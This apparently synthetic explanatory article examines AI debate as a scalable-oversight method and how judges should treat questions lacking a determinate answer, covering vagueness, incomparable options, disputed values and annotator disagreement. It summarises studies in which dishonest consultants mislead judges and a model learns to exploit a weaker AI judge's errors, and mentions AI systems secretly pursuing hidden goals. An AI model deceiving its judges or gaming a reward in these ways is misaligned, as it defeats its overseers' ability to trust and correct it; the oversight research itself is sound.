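# How AI Oversight Should Handle Questions Without a Determinate Correct Answer

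## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and the correct answer it assumes

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, who may be people or weaker AI models. In debate, one method of doing this, two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or another model, who decides which of them is rewarded. Researchers have developed the theory of debate, and mostly tested it, on questions with one correct answer. But people also ask AI systems questions that are vague, leave out something the answer depends on, or divide informed people. It is much less clear what a debate over such a question should reward.

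Oversight of this kind is needed because of how developers train AI models. People say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and training shifts the model towards outputs like those. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studies what happens when they cannot. *Cognitive Science*, one part of its research agenda, gives the example of people who judge computer code but may be unable to tell from reading it whether it will run.

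Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as an answer to this problem. They start with tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a photograph. A person cannot perform other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In harder tasks, the result may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be mistaken and need its own critic. In a debate, this chain of criticism continues until it reaches something the person can check.

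### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so training pushes each to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, the system can answer without debating.

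Debate then works only if telling the truth is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who lies should lose easily, and they hope both debaters will end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They present this as an empirical claim that might be true in some settings and false in others.

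The standard example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice, one of the debaters, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

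The judge in this example never hears about Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers, or Hawaii. The full case for one destination over another is a tree containing every consideration, the replies to it, and the replies to those replies, and no person could read it all. A debate follows only one path down the tree, but that path is evidence about the rest because each debater chose the strongest move it had at every turn. If Bob had a better reply than the expedited passport, he would have used it. For the same reason, a debater may not change course halfway. If Alice answered Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska, and she should lose. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice who can't judge a master's individual moves can still count the score at the end of a game between two masters.

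The example needs a judge who can rank any two destinations. Given such a judge, Alice can be sure of winning only by opening with the best destination, since Bob would otherwise name a better one. A traveller who wants warmth and also wants wilderness, and has no view on how much of one is worth how much of the other, may have no best destination for Alice to name. The game still ends with a winner. (Irving and colleagues do let a debater admit ignorance, provided it can defend the admission.)

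### How researchers test it

Tests of debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the form of consultancy that later experiments have largely kept. Their consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human preferences, in which a model learns to sound right to people who cannot check whether it is.

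Much of the later work is modeled on their experiment. The questions tested comprehension of science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, which the experimenters assigned at random to two debaters who could read the story. Most of the participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation that the judge knew to be genuine. After each round the judge reported a credence in each answer, for example 70% for one and 30% for the other, and chose whether to stop or continue.

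At the end the judge received a score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The judge loses no points for full confidence in the correct answer, one point for an even split, and more than three for a credence of 10% in the correct answer. Judges get the best average score by reporting their honest credences. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's side.

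With human debaters, judges reached the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about two-thirds as long. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate lost its advantage, with judges correct in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute this largely to GPT-4's weakness as an advocate. It quoted the story less than half as densely as people did and was bad at defending wrong answers. The GPT-4 results date from 2023, and newer models argue far better.

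In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges in each condition started with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is real but modest, since random guessing would score 50%. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

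### Where the correct answer comes in

Each of these percentages is the share of verdicts that match a known answer. Michael and colleagues gave one debater the correct option and the other an incorrect one. Carro and colleagues paired a true statement with a false one and told each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side. They feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise come to argue the same position in different words.

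The training experiments also rely on tasks with checkable answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind by having it argue with itself before a weaker AI judge. The model learned to exploit the judge's errors much less than a model trained without a critic. They used mathematics problems because a program can check the final answer, but they say that debate is most needed where no such check exists, and their examples include open-ended research and trade-offs between subjective values. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used code and logic puzzles and found that debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models. They leave open whether the finding carries over to tasks that no program can verify. Using checkable tasks is sensible because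 measuring a judge's accuracy requires known answers, but it means that few experiments address subjective questions.

Suppose both answers to a question about a story are defensible. Under the scoring rule, a judge who recognizes this can report only an even split and loses one point, the same as a judge who has understood nothing. To do better, the judge has to guess which answer the experimenters consider correct. Michael and colleagues told judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, and they acknowledge that a debate over an ambiguous question therefore becomes a debate about what the writer had in mind.

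In the theory the assumption sits deeper, in the definition of the judge. To find out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a simple algorithm, H, that takes a statement and returns one bit: true or false. With one debater, the method can answer any question for which some argument x exists that makes H return true. With two, Alice needs an argument x such that, for every reply y that Bob might make, H still returns true:

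∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

More rounds add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, a judge of very limited ability can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the primes below some enormous number is one such problem. Alice states the total for the whole range and the count for its lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and Bob says which. They keep dividing the disputed half in the same way until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality.

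The prime count has a correct value whether or not anyone knows it, and later theoretical work on debate has kept to problems with a correct answer. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little of a debate the judge has to read. They find that about twenty well-chosen bits can be enough for an input of a million bits. In their model, one debater argues that a fixed function has the value 0 and the other argues that it has the value 1, so exactly one of them is right for every input.

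*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to dealing with untidy questions. It notes that many tasks people want done are subjective or fuzzy, and it proposes a protocol that penalises arguments a small error could overturn. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted in her favour. Bob can check one of the papers she counted at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single error would be enough to reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, Alice loses if her argument depends on such a small margin.

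This protects a debate against a mistaken sub-claim hidden among many sound ones, but it does not help if there is no fact about whether a given paper "supports" the claim. Li and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle that answers every question with 0 or 1. Their main guarantee gives the minimum probability that Alice loses when her answer differs from the correct one, so it does not apply to a question that lacks a correct answer.

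AISI explicitly assumes in its agenda that the outputs being judged have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even where nobody can discern it right away. The institute aims to find and reduce systematic errors in human supervision, and something like this assumption is hard to avoid because an error is a departure from what is right. The assumption fits the code example well, but less so a eulogy or advice on whether to forgive a brother.

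### Judges who disagree

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, four researchers at the institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examine the plan of having AI agents do the research that would make later AI systems safe. They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, can be verified, and experts reliably agree about it. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ on them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, because anyone can do them. The researchers worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

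Debate and related protocols break a hard task into easier pieces for a person to check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these protocols assume a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, while in practice some pieces will be fuzzy too. For example, experts will disagree about how relevant a particular experiment is to whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and a wrong judgment could undermine every safety assessment that cites the experiment. Breaking up a task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question whether this is true for safety research.

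The argument is a strong reason not to rely on a single judge, but it gives little reason to doubt that a correct answer exists. A new AI system either is or is not pursuing a hidden goal, however badly people judge the evidence, and calling human judgement flawed assumes a standard that it fails to meet. When experts disagree, some of them may be wrong, or the question may not have a single correct answer and several of them may be right. Bowkis and colleagues do not need to distinguish these cases, but anyone deciding what a debate should reward does.

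The same ambiguity appears in the data researchers use to test debate. The makers of a dataset usually ask several annotators, people who label or rate items, about each item. They then combine the labels into one gold label, which is treated as the correct answer. The story questions that Michael and colleagues used came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built this way. Three or five annotators read each story without a time limit and chose among four options for each question. The gold label was the majority vote, including the question writer's own choice. It differed from the writer's answer for 274 of 7,620 questions.

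Pang and colleagues also asked the annotators whether each question had one most correct option, had two or more equally correct options, or was unclear. They dropped questions that most annotators found ambiguous or unanswerable, as well as those on which no option won a majority, and kept 6,737. Michael and colleagues then narrowed the selection to questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. Even so, after the debates, their debaters rated the marked answer "totally ambiguous/arguable" in 10% of cases.

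Dataset builders can discard a question that has no single correct answer, but an AI system in use has to respond to it somehow, and whoever trains that system has to decide which responses to reward. How should the debaters and the judge in a debate handle such a question?

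## What it means for a question to have no determinate answer

How to handle a question with no single correct answer depends on why it has none. A question is indeterminate if no single answer correctly settles it, even given all the facts. Many questions that look open are not indeterminate. Nobody knows the digit of pi at the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place, and probably nobody ever will, because the calculation is far beyond any computer. But the digit has a value, so a guess of 7 is either right or wrong.

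Disagreement does not make a question indeterminate. In *No Right Answer?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) mentions the argument over whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower. People still disagree, and the evidence that would convince them may no longer exist, but either he did or he didn't. A contested question, one on which informed people disagree, may therefore have a correct answer or lack one.

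The same essay gives an example of a question that has no answer to find. Charles Dickens never gave David Copperfield, the hero of his novel, a blood type, and nothing in the book makes one type more likely than another. A real boy of the period either had type A blood or did not, even if nobody can now discover which. "I don't know" is an accurate reply about the real boy but a misleading one about Copperfield, because it suggests there is a fact that someone else might know.

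### Three tests

Three tests help to separate these cases: whether more evidence would settle the question, whether more precise wording would, and whether agreement on values would.

The test covers any evidence people could have in principle, including the results of calculation, not just the evidence they have now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not by looking at him. His mother could calculate his body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and check whether it exceeds 30. If the result is close to 30, she could use a weight-for-height chart, and then his ratio of fat to muscle. The difficulty lies in the concept of obesity, and not in her means of measuring it, only if no possible method would settle the matter.

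The wording test is to replace the disputed term with a more exact one and see whether the dispute ends. The values test is to suppose that everyone involved agreed on what matters and how much, and see whether they would then agree on the answer. More than one test can apply to the same question. People who argue about immigration policy, for example, usually disagree partly about its effects, partly about what "beneficial" means, and partly about whose benefit counts. It makes sense to start with evidence, because a question that evidence would settle has a determinate answer even if people argue about it strongly.

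### Readings, presuppositions and borderline cases

An underspecified question has several readings with different answers. Suppose someone asks whether a woman of eighty has any children, and her only son is fifty. "Child" can mean someone's offspring or a young person, so the answer is yes on the first reading and no on the second. The person who asked can settle the matter by saying which meaning they had in mind.

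"Is the King of France bald?" is faulty in a different way, because France has no king. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "the King of France is bald" is false, because part of what it asserts is that such a king exists. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the sentence presupposes that the king exists but does not assert it, so the question of its truth does not arise. A plain "no" would be correct on Russell's account but would leave the asker believing that France has a king who isn't bald. A judge doesn't have to choose between the two accounts, because both philosophers could accept the answer "France has no king", which also corrects the asker's mistake.

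The question "Are viruses alive?" has no determinate answer because "alive" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases. Viruses carry genes and evolve by natural selection, but they have no metabolism of their own and can reproduce only inside a host cell. Biologists know all this, and learning more about viruses would not settle which of these features "alive" requires. More precise questions, such as whether viruses evolve or whether they can reproduce without a host, do have answers.

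The wording test thus gives a "yes" for both the children and the viruses, but the cases differ. Someone who says "I meant offspring" has picked one of the existing meanings of "child". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can resolve a borderline case that way. Its example is a man with two heads who loses one. If we stipulate that "decapitate" means "remove a head", he has been decapitated, but we have replaced the original question with one that merely sounds the same. So asking people what they meant by "alive" may not help, because they never meant anything more precise. Asking why they want to know may be more useful.

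The two problems also affect an existing answer differently. Someone who believes that all bachelors are men has no reason to doubt it on learning that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal. But someone who calls Martha a woman, and then learns that she is younger than she looks and is a borderline case, should withdraw the claim. So a debater who points out a second meaning gives no reason to doubt the first answer as it was meant, while one who shows that the case is borderline undermines it.

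### Theories of vagueness and what a judge should do

Philosophers disagree about how to explain borderline cases, and some of their disagreements would change how a debate should work. Most of them start from the sorites paradox. A one-day-old human being is a child. If a human being is a child at n days old, it is surely still a child at n + 1 days. Applying that rule 36,499 times implies that a person of nearly a hundred is a child. In ordinary logic, anyone who rejects the rule has to accept that, for some number n, a person is a child on day n but not on the next day.

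Supervaluationists accept that sentence but deny that any particular day is the last day of childhood. They consider every way of making a vague term precise that fits its clear uses. On their view, a statement is true if it is true on all of these, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "Bacteria are alive" is true on any reasonable definition of life. "Viruses are alive" is true on definitions that require only genes and evolution but false on those that require a metabolism, so it is neither true nor false.

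Refuting one answer would then no longer establish the other. In an ordinary debate with two possible answers, Bob can win with "no" by refuting Alice's "yes". Supervaluationists reject that inference, because proving that a statement is not true does not prove that it is false. Alice could refute "no" just as Bob refuted "yes", and the judge ought to accept both refutations. A judge who can return only one bit, like the algorithm H in the theory of debate, cannot record that result. A third verdict of "borderline" would help but would not settle every dispute, because "borderline" has borderline cases too.

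Epistemicists hold that childhood has a last day and that vagueness is a form of ignorance. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, explains why nobody can identify that day. A belief that someone is still a child on day n counts as knowledge only if it is not true merely by luck, and for that the person must still be a child on day n + 1. This condition fails on the last day of childhood, so nobody can know on that day that the person is still a child. On this view, the virus question is like the one about the distant digit of pi, except that no amount of calculation would answer it.

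The critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy find such thresholds hard even to imagine. Hartry Field, for example, denies that a rational man can fear that he has just this moment become old. An epistemicist may reply that someone who bets, for each day, that it is not the threshold must lose one of those bets, and so should give each day a small probability of being the threshold. This reply assumes that one of the bets must lose, which the critics dispute.

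Philosophers also disagree about what 50% confidence means in a borderline case. Suppose Ned is borderline old and borderline bald, and a judge has 50% confidence in each description. If the two are independent, ordinary probability theory gives "Ned is old and bald" a probability of 25%. Stephen Schiffer argues that the judge's confidence in the combined claim should stay at 50%, because the uncertainty comes from vagueness rather than missing information. If he is right, a judge's "50%" on a borderline question is not a probability, and scoring rules should not treat it as one.

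Crispin Wright and Stewart Shapiro are more permissive. They hold that one competent speaker may call a borderline case "alive" and another "not alive" without either making a mistake. A trainer who agreed with them could reward both answers. The example of Martha counts against their view. If calling her a woman were just one permissible choice, like spelling "judgement" with an "e", a speaker who learned that she is a borderline case would have no reason to take it back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that people debating a borderline case should be agnostic. None of these accounts gives a judge grounds for marking "alive" as correct and "not alive" as wrong.

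### Options that cannot be ranked

The traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali may have a question that none of the three tests can settle. Suppose she knows all about the weather, prices and passport rules. By "best" she means the holiday she would enjoy most, and only her own values are involved. She may still think neither destination is better, since one offers wilderness and the other warmth.

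It is tempting to call this a tie. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses what she calls the small-improvement argument to show that it may not be one. She traces the argument to a 1974 paper by Ronald de Sousa. Applied to the traveller, it has five steps:

1. Alaska is neither better nor worse than Bali.
2. Alaska with a free extra night is better than Alaska without it.
3. Alaska with the extra night is still not better than Bali.
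4. If Alaska and Bali were equally good, either could replace the other in any comparison. Step 2 would then imply that Alaska with the extra night is better than Bali, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.
5. Therefore Alaska is not better than Bali, not worse, and not equally good.

Options that are tied differ from options that cannot be ranked, because a small improvement to one is enough to break a tie. If two flights are equally good, a small discount on one makes it the better choice, but the traveller's extra night does not have that effect.

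The steps to question are 1 and 3, because one destination may be better even though the traveller can't tell. Chang answers with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, where all that matters is which tastes better to the drinker. The drinker can judge that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not beat the coffee either. Because the drinker's own judgment settles the matter, there is no hidden fact to miss. A sceptic can accept this for drinks and still insist that people are ignorant of the answer where their judgment doesn't settle the matter, as with the better of two careers. Chang replies that a hiring committee that has thoroughly examined two philosophers' work may have positive evidence that neither is more talented, and that the sceptic must explain why careful people would so regularly be wrong about this. This reply is weaker, because careful committees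 do make mistakes. The traveller's case falls between the drinker's and the committee's, since her judgment settles what she likes but she may be wrong about what she will like when she arrives.

If neither holiday is better and they are not equally good, most philosophers would call them incomparable. Chang thinks that many such pairs are instead "on a par", a fourth way to compare. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative in one respect than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. One small change in a single respect should not make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, even if neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Elson (2014), in *Heaps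 and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". It does have the same form as the argument that a centenarian is a child.

The dispute affects what an adviser can properly tell the traveller. Chang's later paper *Hard Choices* argues that each relation calls for a different response. People should choose the better of two options, and they may toss a coin between equals. Between incomparable options they can only "plump" for one, without guidance from reason. When options are on a par, people can commit themselves to something about one of them, such as Alaska's wilderness, which gives them a reason to choose it, or they can drift into one. If this is right, the reason that finally favours Alaska may come from the traveller's own commitment. In that case, no debater could have discovered it beforehand, and a verdict that Alaska is the correct answer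 would be premature until the traveller had made that commitment.

Debate can still rule out some options here. Alaska without the extra night is not worse than Bali, but it is worse than Alaska with the extra night, so a debater can show that the traveller should drop it. However, a system that builds a complete ranking from such pairwise results will make mistakes. Bali is not worse than Alaska with the extra night, so chaining the "not worse" verdicts would wrongly imply that Alaska without the extra night is not worse than Alaska with it.

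### Disputed values

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) list questions that AI systems might debate, such as which restaurant to visit and which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. In their mathematical model, every answer has a distance from the truth, and a debate promotes truth if debaters who play as well as possible always arrive at an answer with distance zero. For the restaurants, they suggest that the distance could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. The immigration policies have no such measure until someone decides whose benefit counts and how much.

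Suppose everyone agreed that one policy would raise average income more and another would help more refugees. People would still disagree about which policy is more beneficial. If they also agreed on how to weigh income against helping refugees, they could usually work out the answer.

The word "beneficial" is contested as well as vague. W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, including democracy and art, are "essentially contested". People who use such a concept agree that it names something valuable, but they dispute what properly counts as an instance, with serious arguments that never settle the matter. Dworkin similarly distinguishes a law that uses a vague term, such as "middle-aged", from one that lays down a concept of which people hold different conceptions. Stipulating that middle age begins at 45 offends nobody's principles, but stipulating that "beneficial" means "raises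 average income" takes a side. Telling debaters to define their terms at the start is therefore neutral for the virus question but not for the immigration question.

Agreement on values would end the argument without proving those values correct. Anyone who believes that moral questions have correct answers can say that the immigration question has one too and is just hard to answer.

### Does every question have a right answer?

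The best-known defence of a position like this is Dworkin's argument about law. He imagines a legislature that has declared "sacrilegious" contracts invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether Sunday contracts are sacrilegious. The legislators are now evenly split, and few of them thought about the question when they voted. Dworkin argues that there is probably a right answer, whereas many people would conclude that there is none and that the judge has to make one up.

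He first denies that a vague word in a statute makes the law vague, because lawyers also have rules for reading statutes. One possible rule is that a vague statute changes the law only in cases it indisputably covers, in which case Tom's contract stands. Such a rule can give a definite legal result even though the word "sacrilegious" does not.

Dworkin also thinks a claim can be true even if its supporters can't prove it to every rational person who knows the physical facts and the facts about people's behaviour and thoughts. He imagines scholars who discuss David Copperfield by asking which claims about him best explain what Dickens wrote. They often disagree, but each can recognise a good argument on the other side, and it would be odd to tell them that no argument is better than any other. Dworkin thinks law works in a similar way. The right answer follows from the best justification of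 the settled law, judged by how well the justification fits that law and how good it is as political morality. He thinks cases in which neither side has the better argument must be "extremely rare" in a legal system with as much settled law as those of the United States and Britain.

Farago (1980), in *Judicial Cybernetics*, finds this claim untenable but keeps much of the rest of the theory. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, defends it on the ground that the logic of moral argument already includes the idea that people can be mistaken. That is a good reason to think that some answers are wrong, but not that exactly one is right. The traveller who wants warmth and wilderness would be mistaken to choose an industrial estate in winter, but knowing this doesn't help her decide between Alaska and Bali.

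Even if Dworkin is right about law, his argument does not extend to every question. It depends on a large body of settled material and on accepted ways of reasoning from it, and nothing comparable governs the word "alive". He says that the question of Copperfield's blood type has no right answer. His argument that questions without right answers are rare also rests largely on how unlikely an exact tie is, but options that cannot be ranked are not tied. Dworkin acknowledged this possibility, writing that under some moral theories a case without a right answer would need a more problematic kind of indeterminacy or incommensurability, and that nobody had yet shown it to exist. The small-improvement argument is one attempt to show that it does.

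Dorf on Law's *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (2013) makes a more practical objection. Even if Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, Hercules, can in theory reach right answers without persuading anyone else, that is "largely beside the point" when actual people cannot agree.

How much this matters for AI oversight depends on whether people can make progress towards the answer. If there is a sharp boundary between living and non-living things but nobody can ever locate it, a judge cannot report where it lies and a trainer cannot reward the right answer. Almost the only change is that the accurate reply becomes "nobody can know" instead of "there is no answer". But in the case of Tom's contract, if Dworkin is right, lawyers have real reasons for preferring one side, and a judge who has heard both can say which case is stronger and how confident they are. A debate could improve that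 judgement, although researchers could not measure the improvement against a known answer.

His argument is also a reason not to call a question indeterminate too quickly. One lawyer may think the reasons favour Tom, another that they favour Tim, and a third that neither side has the better case. The third lawyer is also making a claim about the case and needs arguments for it. A judge who declares a question open merely because the debaters still disagree risks false balance, which means treating a question as open when it has a well-supported answer.

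The table lists the most informative true reply for each kind of question, with the distant digit of pi included for contrast.

| Kind of question | Example | Test that identifies it | Most informative true reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown but determinate | What is the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi? | Evidence, including calculation, would settle it. | It has a value that nobody knows; each digit from 0 to 9 deserves a credence of about 10%. |
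| Several readings | Does a woman of eighty with a son of fifty have any children? | More precise wording would settle it, and the asker can say which meaning they had in mind. | Yes, if "children" means offspring; no, if it means young people. |
| False presupposition | Is the King of France bald? | Evidence shows that something the question takes for granted is untrue. | France has no king. |
| Vague term, borderline case | Are viruses alive? | More precise wording would give an answer, but only to a different question. | They are a borderline case: they have genes and evolve, but they cannot reproduce outside a host cell. |
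| Options that cannot be ranked | Alaska or Bali? | None of the three tests settles it, and a small improvement to one option does not make it the better one. | Alaska is better for wilderness and Bali for warmth; neither is better overall, so the choice is the traveller's. |
| Disputed values | Which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial? | People who agree on the facts still disagree, and agreement on values would settle it. | The likely effects of each policy, and which policy is better under each of the main views about whose benefit counts. |

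## What disagreement among annotators shows

The three tests must be applied to one question at a time by someone who understands it well, and builders of large datasets cannot do this for every item. They usually have a few labels per item, and on some items the labels differ. This disagreement may be evidence that a question is indeterminate, but the strength of that evidence depends on why the annotators disagreed.

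### Four causes

The simplest cause is a mistake. An annotator misreads a sentence, presses the wrong key or stops concentrating.

Annotators may disagree because the item itself is unclear. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", whose grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk.

Unclear instructions have a similar effect. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) describes an online comment that criticises men for calling their girlfriends abusive names. Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive. Some people seem to judge such a comment by the words it repeats, and others by what its writer meant. Telling the annotators which standard to use might have removed most of the disagreement.

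Finally, annotators differ in lasting ways. One takes offence more easily than another, or knows more medicine, and the difference affects their labels on item after item.

These causes can combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. It notes that ambiguous wording can lead people from different groups to read the same text in systematically different ways.

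Only some disagreement among annotators bears on whether a question has a determinate answer. Disagreement caused by a mistake shows at most that the question may be hard. If the instructions were unclear, annotators may have answered two different questions, each with a correct answer. Lasting disagreement may come from different values, which can leave a question without a determinate answer. It may also come from unequal knowledge, in which case the better-informed side is probably right.

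### From noise to human label variation

For a long time, machine learning researchers treated nearly all disagreement among annotators as mistakes. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, trace this to the assumption in the field's standard textbooks that each item has one true label. Majority voting makes sense under that assumption. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time.

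Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that the assumption of a single correct label suits questions such as "Does this image contain a bird?" but does not suit many others. For example, when someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies "I'm just mad at my agent", annotators can reasonably classify the reply as either a yes or a no. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators' labels that are not mistakes. She avoided "disagreement" because it implies that the views involved cannot all be right.

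However, human label variation also occurs on questions that have a determinate answer. Plank lists annotator uncertainty as one source of variation, along with ambiguity and questions that have several correct answers. For example, two careful annotators who are unsure of a date may make different best guesses, even though the date is a matter of fact.

### Splits that remain as annotators are added

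If disagreement were only noise, more annotators would make the true answer clearer. Researchers have tested this mainly on natural language inference, a task in which annotators read one sentence and decide whether a second follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 annotators, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Removing unreliable annotators and pairs with too few usable judgements left 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each.

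They reasoned that if a pair has one true value and annotators miss it by random amounts, the judgements should form a single bell curve, wider for harder pairs. For each pair, they fitted one bell curve to most of the judgements, and also a mixture that could include several. They then tested which better predicted ten judgements they had held back, so that they would not mistake a chance cluster for a real one. For most pairs, the judgements clustered around one value, but for 20% of pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight. For example, annotators disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it with force.

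In a smaller study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, annotators disagreed more when they had more context. The study addressed the objection that people disagree about isolated sentences because each person fills in the missing context differently. Annotators compared single words, whole sentences, or a sentence with a full paragraph, and the variance in their judgements was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Shown only the words, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought picnicking was ruled out and a smaller group still thought it was possible.

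Reading a paragraph is more tiring than reading a word or a sentence, which could explain the wider spread. Fatigue would not explain separate clusters, and the evidence for clusters also grew between words and sentences, though not measurably between sentences and paragraphs. The researchers suggest that people given little context fall back on the same default reading, in which case some of the agreement on short items comes from habit.

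In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) studied close votes among annotators. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 inference items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed, and they collected 100 new labels for each. To check the quality of the work, they mixed in items on which more than 95% of people agree, and blocked anyone who got more than a quarter of those wrong. They couldn't use agreement on the other items as a check because disagreement was what they wanted to study.

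Items that had split the original five annotators three to two got very different results from 100 new annotators. For one item, annotators judged whether a description of a person gliding under a huge parachute implies that the person is "falling to safety". Of the new annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. For another, they judged whether a description of a woman wearing headphones implies that she is listening to music. Three of the original five chose entailment, but 93 of the new 100 chose neutral. If only 7% of people favour entailment, three or more of five random annotators will choose it about once in 300 items. Either the original majority was such an accident or the new annotators, whom the researchers had screened and trained, applied a stricter standard. The majority label changed for 25% of the items from one source dataset and 32% of those from the other.

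The larger samples were much more stable. When a separate group of 100 people labelled 200 items from each dataset, their most common label matched the first group's for 94% of the items in one dataset and 86% in the other.

If a second large group of annotators splits the same way as the first, the cause can't be momentary carelessness, but it could be a shared mistake. If half of all readers misunderstand a word, the next hundred will divide in half too. The split also leaves unclear what each annotator thought. Nie and colleagues told uncertain annotators to pick the best category, so a 50–50 split among 100 annotators might mean that 50 were sure of each answer or that all 100 found both reasonable.

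### Asking annotators to check their own labels

Counting labels cannot distinguish shared mistakes from reasonable differences, but asking annotators for their reasons may help. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators trained in computational linguistics gave each of 500 ChaosNLI items one or more labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

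In one item, the text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as five or six cents each. Annotators judged whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two chose neutral because the text gives a lowest price but no highest price. Another chose contradiction, explaining that the text says five or six cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected this explanation, although two of the other three accepted it.

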